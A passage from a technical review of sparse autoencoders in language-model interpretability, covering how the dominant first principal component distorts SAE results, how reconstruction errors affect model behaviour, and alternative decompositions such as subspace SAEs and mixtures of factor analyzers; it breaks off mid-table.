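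But the finding depends on how one measures importance. In GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70% when the ranking ignored the first token. Replacing active values with other active values of the same latent, rather than zero, raised it to 83%. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounted for 70–78% of the variance, the top 50 were already more reproducible than the average latent.

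### How PC1 hides the rest of the error

PC1 also makes reconstruction look better than it is, as in the vision model described earlier. Let w be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up. Dividing by the total variance gives

FVU = w × FVU₁ + (1 − w) × FVU_rest

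where FVU₁ is the fraction of PC1's own variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and FVU_rest is the same fraction for all other directions together. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In these experiments, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1's share of the variance, w, is 0.99888, so an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 99.89% of the variance. The actual SAE explains 99.96% (FVU = 0.00037), but it leaves 0.00037/0.00112, or 33%, of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

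Whether this affects published SAEs depends on how their makers treated extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs without the special tokens that start a text. For most of these SAEs, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 was only 2–6% larger than the reported one. The difference was larger in the middle layers of the Gemma models. One SAE for layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B left 18% of the total variance unexplained, but 28% of the variance outside PC1. For Gemma Scope 2, the newer collection for Gemma 3, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was typically twice the reported one.

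### Two remedies

The easier remedy is to add a penalty on latent size to the TopK objective. In the example with two latents, their values add up to a/cos θ, which is smallest when θ is zero and both latents point along PC1. The penalty should therefore favour latents aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, it raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active latents and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

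The penalty worked somewhat differently than the two-latent example suggests. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up most of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred in other runs, compared with 3% before. The penalty seems to have made one solution better than the others, although that solution is not simple.

The more thorough remedy, PC1 bypass, removes PC1 from the activations before training and adds it back to the SAE's output, so the SAE only has to reconstruct the remaining directions.

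| Model | Variance along PC1 | Top 50 that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, bypass | Unexplained outside PC1, standard | Unexplained outside PC1, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 87% | 93.5% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
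| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 92% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Bypass improved reconstruction most in Qwen. On tokens with massive activations, Qwen's standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. With Bypass, replacing activations with their reconstructions also damaged Qwen's predictions 44% less, compared with 1% to 11% less in the other models.

The latents that ranked highest after bypass were also more useful for controlling some models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. This never worked with standard SAEs in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B, but with bypass it worked 7% of the time in GPT-2 and 38% in Pythia-1.4B. For an existing SAE, leaving latents partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking gives much of the same benefit.

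With bypass, between 44% and 68% of all latents in the dictionary recurred across runs, about as many as before, so most of the instability of SAE features has some other cause. Delisle and Tan tried removing up to 50 principal components in Pythia-160M, but this made the top latents no more reproducible than removing the first one or two.

PC1 also doesn't account for the gap in reconstruction. The standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and bypass reduced this by less than 5% of its value in every model except Qwen. These SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per dimension and five million tokens of training data, so larger ones would do better. Even at this size, they did much better than PCA, which left 34–74% unexplained with 64 further components. The activations outside PC1 therefore contain a good deal of structure that a sparse dictionary can use, but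 the remaining error is spread over many directions.

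## Does the unexplained part affect what the network does?

An SAE's error can be large and spread over many directions without mattering to the network, because later layers may not use it. The share of variance explained doesn't show whether they do. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. A reconstruction that loses the second coordinate explains 99% of the variance but removes everything the next layer uses, while one that loses the first explains only 1% and leaves that layer's output unchanged. To find out what matters, researchers alter an activation and measure the change in the model's output.

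Most of them use the KL divergence. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ before the change and qᵢ after it, then

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero if the two predictions are identical. A shift from 50:50 to 57:43 between two tokens gives about 0.01. For a small error e, the divergence is roughly

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. The harm therefore depends on where the error points as well as on its length. G also changes with the text, so a direction can matter for one prediction and not for another.

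### How the interventions work

In a splicing test, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation and the remaining layers run as usual. Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered,

(L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L is the cross-entropy and L_removed comes from deleting the activation altogether. This share can be flattering. If L is 3 for the original model, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with no activation, the share is 94%, yet perplexity has gone up by 65%. Splicing also tests the whole error at once, so it can't separate the harm done by what the SAE left out from the harm done by the error it introduced.

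Ablation removes a single component, by setting it to zero or to its average. The drawback is that the altered activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces, so the output can change even if the component carried no information. Exchanging components between inputs reduces this problem:

x ← x − Px + Px′

Here P projects onto the component under test, and x′ is an activation from another input. If the output stays the same, the component's exact value didn't matter for that prediction. If the output changes to what the model would produce for the other input, the component carries the relevant information.

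### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the effects of replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and with random points the same distance away. In the residual stream, the reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did. This looked pathological, as if SAEs were systematically losing something important.

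But the errors in this control had the same variance in every direction, like unstructured Gaussian noise. Suppose the output depends equally on 50 of the 768 directions, and those 50 hold 80% of the variance. An error that is equally likely to point anywhere has, on average, 6.5% of its squared length in those directions. A random error with the same covariance as the activations has 80% there, so by the formula above it does about twelve times the damage. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to random directions that weren't matched to the activations' covariance, and used covariance-matched ones instead.

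Heimersheim and Mendel were testing whether GPT-2 suppresses small errors, as a network in superposition might have to do because of interference, rather than testing SAEs. In their example, an activation could rotate by about 40 degrees in a random direction before the predictions changed much. They found no such plateau around random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The predictions also changed sooner when an activation moved towards another real activation than when it moved towards a random vector, which suggested that the model was especially sensitive to real feature directions.

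Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that last comparison. The direction from an activation x to another activation y is y − x, which includes −x. If x and y are perpendicular and equally long, this direction has a cosine of −0.71 with x, which means that much of the perturbation weakens x. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to x. Averaged over two million tokens, these directions had less effect. It also made little difference whether the two activations were real or random with a matching covariance. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result about sensitive directions.

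Compared with the new control, SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6, the errors and the control produced nearly the same KL divergence across SAEs with different L0. At other layers, the new control was generally closer to the SAE errors than the old one was, but the gap varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. A fairer control might reduce the gap further, because the step from x to its reconstruction points partly along −x. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and has 10% of the squared length of x, its cosine with x is −0.32, compared with about zero for the new control.

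The errors are still harmful. If they were noise that later layers are insensitive to, splicing in a reconstruction would do much less damage than the control, but at layer 6 it does about as much. The SAE's errors evidently lie in directions that matter about as much as those in which activations ordinarily differ.

Engels and colleagues measured how much the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE's error hurt performance by adding each back to the reconstruction. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. So the nonlinear part does affect the network's output, at least for SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the only ones they tested this way. But adding it back also corrects mistakes the SAE introduced, so the result is weak evidence that the network uses a dense signal.

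One could test this more directly by replacing each token's SAE error with another token's, so that the activation becomes SAE(x) + e(x′). If the predictions hardly changed, they would depend little on the particular error at each token. A large change would be harder to interpret, because e(x′) would not correct the mistakes in SAE(x) as e(x) does.

There is also some evidence that a list of active latents leaves out something that affects GPT-2's behavior. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The artificial activations behaved more realistically when their latents matched the statistics and geometry of those in real activations, but they still lacked the plateaus. This could be because a dense component was missing, or because the method left out relationships between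 latents.

### Training SAEs on their effect

If variance is a poor guide to what matters, an SAE could train on its effect instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed such an SAE. Its output replaces the activation during training, and the loss is

KL between the original and spliced predictions + φ‖z‖₁

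where φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty on the latents z. The language model's own weights stay frozen. An end-to-end SAE like this gets no reward for reconstructing the activation. It might therefore reach the right output through a different computation, so Braun and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty on reconstruction errors in all later layers.

For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they compared three SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

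| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in cross-entropy | Length of output relative to activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as the standard SAE, although their outputs were much shorter than the activations (excluding the first token of each text) and matched their direction less closely. The model can tolerate shorter outputs because each block normalises the residual stream before reading it. Much of the activation's variance was therefore unnecessary for predicting ordinary text about as well as the standard SAE allowed. But none of the three SAEs matched the original model, and the experiment doesn't show what is needed to close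 the remaining cross-entropy gap of 0.12 to 0.15.

The pure end-to-end SAE also had two serious drawbacks. Different random seeds produced quite different latents, and activations in later layers were far from their original values. The SAE had apparently learned one of many ways to produce an output similar to the original. The version with the extra penalty was much better on both counts, and by the last layers its errors were about as small as those of the standard SAE.

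Lee and Heimersheim tested how strongly latents affect the output by moving activations along the directions of latents that were inactive in the text. Latents trained end-to-end had no more effect than standard ones, and those from the pure end-to-end version had the least. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the pure end-to-end version's directions are spread more evenly over the space. They also found that latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. Only some SAEs had latents with more effect than the covariance-matched control, so the model is not always especially sensitive to a latent's direction.

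### A high-variance direction that barely matters

Braun and colleagues also studied the direction for which the standard SAE had used 593 latents and the end-to-end SAE had used two. This direction is PC1 at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where the massive activation on the first token dominates. The end-to-end SAE with the extra penalty reproduced it almost perfectly on the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between input and output, but the correlation was only 0.262 on other tokens.

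When they swapped this component between inputs at every position after the first, the KL divergence was 0.01, smaller than for any other of the first 30 principal components. Delisle and Tan found that GPT-2 does need the extreme value on the first token, so the same direction can be essential at one position and almost irrelevant at the rest.

This is good evidence against treating variance as importance, but weak evidence about broadband structure, because it concerns one direction and a signal spread over hundreds could behave quite differently. The KL divergence is also an average over ordinary web text. An average of 0.01 could mean that the exchange changed nothing on 99% of tokens and produced a divergence of 1 on the remaining 1%.

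### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers who trace a computation through several layers must decide how to handle the errors at every layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

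They used this replacement to build attribution graphs, which show how the parts of a prompt lead to a particular output. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for open models. The nodes include the active latents, the input tokens and the candidate outputs. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, with attention patterns held at their values for that prompt. Each token and layer also has an error node, which holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, so that together the nodes add up to what the model computed. Error nodes have edges to later nodes but no incoming edges, so the graph shows what an error influences but not what caused it.

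The replacement score measures how much of the computation avoids error nodes. It is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output reaches an input token before an error node. At each step, the walk follows one of the edges into the current node, chosen with probability proportional to its strength. The score was 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder that had the same number of latents.

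Much of this improvement probably comes from shorter paths. The average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and a shorter path has fewer chances to reach an error node. If every step carries the same risk, a score of 0.37 over 3.7 steps means that 76% of steps avoid an error, compared with 81% for a score of 0.61 over 2.3 steps. At the old rate of 76%, the shorter paths alone would have raised the score to about 0.54. The calculation is rough because path lengths vary, but it suggests that the errors at each step became only slightly less important.

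The cross-layer transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%, but 39% of the weighted paths led back to an error node. Small errors at each layer can add up to a large gap in the explanation. The share of paths that lead to error nodes doesn't measure how the output would change without those nodes. It counts an edge's strength regardless of its sign, so two errors that cancel each other still raise it. It also doesn't show whether the errors contain a dense signal, rare features or mistakes by the transcoder.

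By their own estimate in a 2025 companion study, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes are only one reason for the failures. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why a token attends to one earlier token and not another.

Graphs made from SAE latents also need error nodes. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a method by Marks and colleagues that adds them for each major component of a transformer, in the hope that only a few will matter. But according to Braun and colleagues, a significant part of some measured effects passed through the errors.

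### A small component with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that a small part of an activation can produce most of its effect on what the network does. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, and tested them mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

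Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change at layer ℓ and token t on the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. To a first approximation this effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives describes it. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is the residual stream. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The average over many texts removes effects that depend on a single context.

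There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions may span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity, as the set of vectors that can be written as a positive combination of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance.

The researchers computed a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation after a prompt to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. To compare the J-space component with the rest, they split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

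In the experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs on 59% of trials with the J-space parts and 5% with the remainders. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the network, so even the small effect of the remainders seems to have passed through the J-space.

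Two features of this experiment favour the J-space. The researchers chose its directions for their effect on output words, so it isn't surprising that these directions affected which word the model named. The researchers also gave every perturbation the same length. The J-space part is about a quarter as long as the concept vector, so this scaled it up nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The result therefore doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural strength. The comparison at equal strength may also partly reflect how later layers treat these directions. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified J-space directions by up to about ten times as much as random ones.

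The results of a test of two-step reasoning are harder to explain by the choice of directions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. Exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues then represented such intermediate concepts by average activations, without using the lens, and split these vectors as before. Across 90 prompts, exchanging the J-space part made the answer that matched the new concept the most likely output 61% of the time. Exchanging the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the J-space coordinates fixed.

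The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects what the network does, because later layers can use it to write the concept into the J-space.

The remainder also shouldn't be called broadband, because an SAE can already represent much of it sparsely. Only a small fraction of SAE latents align with the J-space, and many of the others represent syntax and similar bookkeeping. The experiment shows that a component containing most of the variance can have little effect on a given answer, but it doesn't isolate the part that SAEs fail to explain.

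### The same information in a different task

Other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show how much the result depends on the task. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

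An even clearer example is a task in which the model had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. Number words were absent from the J-space, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65. To break lines, the model must therefore rely on the count in some other form, which this intervention doesn't change.

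The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning almost to zero but hardly affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less than those in the reasoning test, so an average over web text would have made the J-space look fairly unimportant. Researchers could overlook a dense component in the same way if it mattered for only a few difficult tasks.

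## Which decompositions make room for dense structure?

In an SAE, a dense signal can only go into dense latents or the reconstruction error. Some other decompositions add a dense component to the sparse one. Others still use only a few parts per token, but let each part be a subspace, a region or a convex shape instead of a single direction. These larger parts can hold richer features, but a few of them still can't capture a signal spread over a thousand directions.

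### A low-rank part plus a sparse part

Suppose we collect activations in a matrix X, with one column per token and one row per neuron. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, worked out when one can split such a matrix into

X = L + S

where L has low rank and S has few nonzero entries, which may be arbitrarily large. This looks hopeless at first, because there are twice as many unknowns as measurements. Their method takes the L and S that add up to X and minimise

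‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, which measure how far the matrix extends along each of its principal directions. Penalising the nuclear norm favours a low rank, just as penalising the L1 norm favours few nonzero entries.

For an n × n matrix, λ = 1/√n works without tuning. With n = 100, λ is 0.1. A matrix of ones then has a penalty of 100 in L and 1,000 in S, so it belongs in L. A matrix with ones only on the diagonal has a penalty of 100 in L and 10 in S, so it belongs in S.

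Candès and colleagues proved that this method almost always recovers both parts exactly if the singular vectors of L are spread over many coordinates and the nonzero entries of S are randomly placed. The rank of L can be nearly proportional to n, and a fixed fraction of the entries of S can be nonzero.

Both conditions are necessary in some form. A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and rank one, so the data can't determine whether it belongs to L or S. Massive activations are similarly ambiguous because they occupy a few coordinates at a few positions, which makes them both sparse and low-rank. The split also fails if all of S's nonzero entries are in one column, because they could cancel that column of L.

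A more serious problem for language models is that S has to be sparse in the neuron basis. A feature whose direction involves every neuron contributes to every entry of a column, so even one active feature per token can make every entry of S nonzero. To allow for superposition, we would have to replace S with a product DZ, where D is an unknown dictionary and Z is a sparse code. The theorem doesn't cover this case.

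L is also low-rank, not broadband. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) mentions an extension that adds a small, dense third term, X = L + S + N. A broadband component would go into N, the noise term.

The best-known application is surveillance video, where each column of the matrix is a frame, L captures the stationary background, and S captures people walking through it. If the columns were instead the tokens of a single text, L might capture what persists, such as the topic that the context-binding latents seemed to store, and S might capture what each token adds. But shuffling the columns changes neither norm, so the method would split each token the same way if the tokens were in random order. L captures whatever a few directions can describe, even if it changes quickly. To isolate slow signals, the objective would need a term that compares neighbouring tokens, such as a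 penalty on the change in L from one column to the next.

### A dense dictionary beside the sparse one

Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, used two dictionaries:

y = Ax + Bu

The code u is sparse and the code x can have any number of nonzero entries. Ordinary sparse coding with noise would discard Ax, but this method tries to recover it too.

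Suppose we know A and B, and u has at most s nonzero entries. Then only one pair (Ax, u) fits y if any 2s columns of B are linearly independent and their span shares only the zero vector with the span of A. The condition involves 2s columns because two candidate codes can differ in up to 2s entries, as in Peng and colleagues' theorem. To find the pair, Tasissa and colleagues minimise ‖Ax‖² + ‖u‖₁ among all pairs that reproduce y, and they prove that this works under further assumptions about how A and B arise. The main idea of the proof is to project y onto the directions perpendicular to A's span, which removes the dense part and leaves an ordinary sparse coding problem.

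This condition allows a large dense part. With 60 active sparse directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a typical dense subspace could have up to 2,304 − 120 = 2,184 dimensions. But a unique decomposition is only useful if small errors don't change it much, and the worst-case error grows as 1/sin θ, where θ is the smallest angle between the two spans. For random directions, a dense subspace with a tenth of the dimensions gives an angle of about 58 degrees and multiplies errors by up to 1.2. With nine tenths of the dimensions, the angle is about 5 degrees and the factor is 11. So a dense part that fills most of the space is hard to separate in practice, even when the decomposition is unique.

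In a network we also have to learn A and B, which introduces another ambiguity. For any matrix C of the right shape,

Ax + Bu = A(x − Cu) + (B + AC)u

The code u is equally sparse on both sides. The data therefore determine each sparse direction only up to a vector in the dense subspace, since we can add any such vector to the direction and adjust x to compensate. The penalty on ‖Ax‖² selects the version with the smallest dense part. This choice is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the network separates the dense and sparse parts in the same way. The choice matters when steering a model with columns of B, since different versions can have different effects.

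Tasissa and colleagues also built an autoencoder on this model and tested it on natural images, where it removed noise better than purely sparse versions. A captured the low spatial frequencies and B the high ones, so the dense part of an image has a natural interpretation as smooth variation in brightness. Nobody has shown that the dense and sparse parts of a language model's representations can be distinguished as simply.

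### Linear side channels

A transcoder can have a dense side channel in the form of a linear skip connection. Its prediction for an MLP input x is then

ŷ = Dz(x) + Wx + c

where z(x) is the sparse code and W is an unrestricted matrix, trained together with the rest. The same trick would ruin an SAE. Its input is also its target, so W could simply be the identity matrix, and the sparse code would have nothing left to do. An SAE's side channel therefore has to be narrow. PC1 bypass, for example, only lets a single direction through.

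A skip connection can take over some dense latents exactly. Consider an antipodal pair with encoder directions e and −e, dictionary directions d and −d, and no offsets. Its output is

ReLU(e·x) d − ReLU(−e·x) d = (e·x) d

This is a linear function of x, so W can represent it and free both latents. A ReLU latent that is active on every token is also linear in x, apart from a constant, so W can represent it too. We therefore expect a transcoder with a skip connection to have fewer dense latents and to use its sparse code for the nonlinear part.

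The matrix W is hard to interpret because it has over five million entries for Gemma 2 2B, but its effects are easy to calculate. If an earlier latent writes direction d into the MLP's input, the latent's effect through the skip connection is exactly Wd, whatever else is active, so one can trace influence through W without labeling any of its directions.

Another option is to change the network to suit the sparse code. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept an SAE fixed and added trained low-rank matrices to the language model's weights. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy that inserting the SAE causes. The method is a practical way to get a more interpretable model, but it explains the adapted model, and we learn little about how the original used the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

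### Features that fill a subspace

The other approach is to keep a short list of active features but let each one have several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, model an activation as

h = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + noise

Each Vᵢ is a basis for the subspace of feature i, zᵢ is a short vector of coordinates, and only a few of the zᵢ are nonzero. If an SAE can't activate one latent per dimension, it has to cover the subspace with many directions, as with the circle for the time of day.

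Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on how many. Suppose a feature takes values all over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and an SAE may use only k atoms (dictionary directions) for it, with k less than d. Any k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace, and the share of the sphere within a distance ε of it is roughly (ε/t)^(d−k). With N atoms there are at most Nᵏ such subspaces. To cover the sphere, Nᵏ(ε/t)^(d−k) must therefore be at least some constant, which gives

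N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

The number of atoms grows without limit as the permitted error ε goes to zero. How quickly it grows depends on k. For a feature with six dimensions:

| Active atoms k | Exponent | Increase in the bound when the error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| 6 | none | six atoms suffice, with no error |

The bound applies only if the SAE has fewer active atoms for the feature than the feature has dimensions. An SAE with an L0 of 60 or more can easily activate six atoms for the days of the week. This may be why Michaud and colleagues found so few signs of tiling in real SAEs.

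Dalili and Mahdavi's second argument doesn't depend on a tight limit, but it works only for the L1 penalty, and they don't claim the same for TopK. Suppose the two axes of a plane are already atoms. Representing the point (1, 1) with them takes values that add up to 2, while a single atom pointing straight at it would need a value of only √2, or about 1.41. The extra atom lowers the penalty without letting the dictionary express anything new. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any additional direction within a feature's subspace lowers the average loss in this way, provided the penalty is not too strong.

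Their experiment with artificial data shows this limit. Each activation was a sum of four features with up to 16 dimensions each. With 64 latents active per input, a TopK SAE used about 32 latents for each 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With only 32 active, it used 647 per 16-dimensional feature but explained only 47% of the variance in the feature's subspace. It used eight latents for each four-dimensional feature in both cases.

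### What subspace SAEs gain and lose

The proposed alternative, SASA, divides the code into K groups of r coordinates. For group k, the encoder computes Eₖh. The s groups with the longest vectors Eₖh stay active, and the decoder adds up their contributions DₖEₖh. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖*

Coordinates within a group have no sparsity penalty and can be negative. The nuclear norm lets a group use fewer than r dimensions if fewer are enough to represent the feature.

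Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 4,096 groups of six coordinates and 20 groups active per token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that also had 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates.

| Measure | Best of the three SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption, all main latents off | 21.4% | 8.7% |
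| Average absorption for ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member from six coordinates | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families included months, colours and animals. SASA shows much less feature absorption, and its groups separate the members of a family better. However, it leaves 1.3% of the loss unrecovered, about four times as much as the best SAE.

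Some of this advantage comes from comparing a whole SASA group with a single SAE latent in the family test, since six directions can respond to every month more easily than one can. With groups of two coordinates, absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate. On first letters, where the test scored individual coordinates for every model, BatchTopK did slightly better than SASA at an L0 of 60.

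The groups affect the model's output. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B prompts in which the next word should be a month. They then removed the activation's component in one group's subspace at the position of a month named earlier in the prompt. The total probability of month names fell from 86% to 41%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Within that subspace, the average positions of the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order.

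Subspace features relax the assumption that each feature is a single direction, but keep the assumption that there are few of them. SASA still describes each token with 120 numbers, so most of a component spread over 1,000 dimensions would end up in the reconstruction error, as in any SAE.

Changing the encoder doesn't remove this limit either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) introduces an SAE that selects one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and chooses the next latent to fit what is left. This helps with hierarchical features, such as a species within a family of animals, because the second latent chosen can depend on the first. But the SAE still needs a dictionary that can represent the activation sparsely, and no dictionary of manageable size can do that for Gaussian noise.

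### Regions with their own local axes

An activation space may look high-dimensional as a whole but have few dimensions in any one neighbourhood. Dalili and Mahdavi sorted GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and computed 16 principal components for each. Projecting each activation onto up to 16 of these local subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, while projecting onto 256 global components captured 74.5%. Both methods used up to 256 dimensions per activation.

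Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model this with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s. The model assumes that each activation comes from one of K regions, and that within region k

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, Wₖ is a matrix with R columns that span a local subspace, and z is a standard Gaussian vector with R entries. The noise ε is independent for each neuron. The activations in a region therefore form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

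Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix that all regions share. A broadband component would go into ε, which isn't zero but has no further structure. Because Ψ is diagonal in the neuron basis, the model also depends on a choice of coordinates that is arbitrary in the residual stream.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on 100 million activations from each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and R = 10. They used K-means clustering to find initial centres, then adjusted all parameters by gradient descent to make the activations as probable as possible. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an activation belongs to each region. Usually one region has most of the probability, so the explanation of an activation has two parts, that region's centre and the local offset from it.

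Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. As the number of regions grew, more of Gemma's became narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so a concept like emotion may occupy a whole cluster of regions.

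The two-part explanations were also easy to interpret. Weighted by length, 96% of an MFA decomposition made sense in context, compared with 29% of an SAE decomposition. But the comparison used only 50 activations per method, and the criteria differed. Human annotators judged whether a local offset placed an activation near similar ones, while a language model judged whether existing labels for SAE latents fitted the text.

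### What regions are good for

Shafran and colleagues steered the models by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x ← (1 − α)x + αμₖ

For SAEs, the intervention added a multiple of a latent's direction instead. A language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median score for MFAs was roughly double that for SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although MFAs did worse at one Llama layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. The comparison with SAEs is evidence that the MFA centres are useful targets, but it doesn't test the local subspaces, because the MFA intervention didn't use them.

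In localization tests, the researcher tries to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, such as a city's continent, and to change the model's answer by intervening on that part alone. MFAs beat SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. They did slightly better than the best supervised method at isolating the continent, but 12 to 21 points worse at isolating the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

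These MFAs were much smaller than the ones used for steering, and Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own data. The SAE scores came from an earlier study with large SAEs, so some of the difference may be due to the training data. The geography tasks are also weak evidence that regions matter, because a single factor analyzer with no regions did as well as the mixture, and so did the centres without local subspaces. The multiple-choice task required both the regions and their local subspaces. Gemma's score was 80% with the full mixture, 39% with only the centres, and 35% with a single factor analyzer.

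MFAs reconstruct activations less accurately than SAEs in some layers, but not in all. The table gives the mean squared error on Wikipedia text.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
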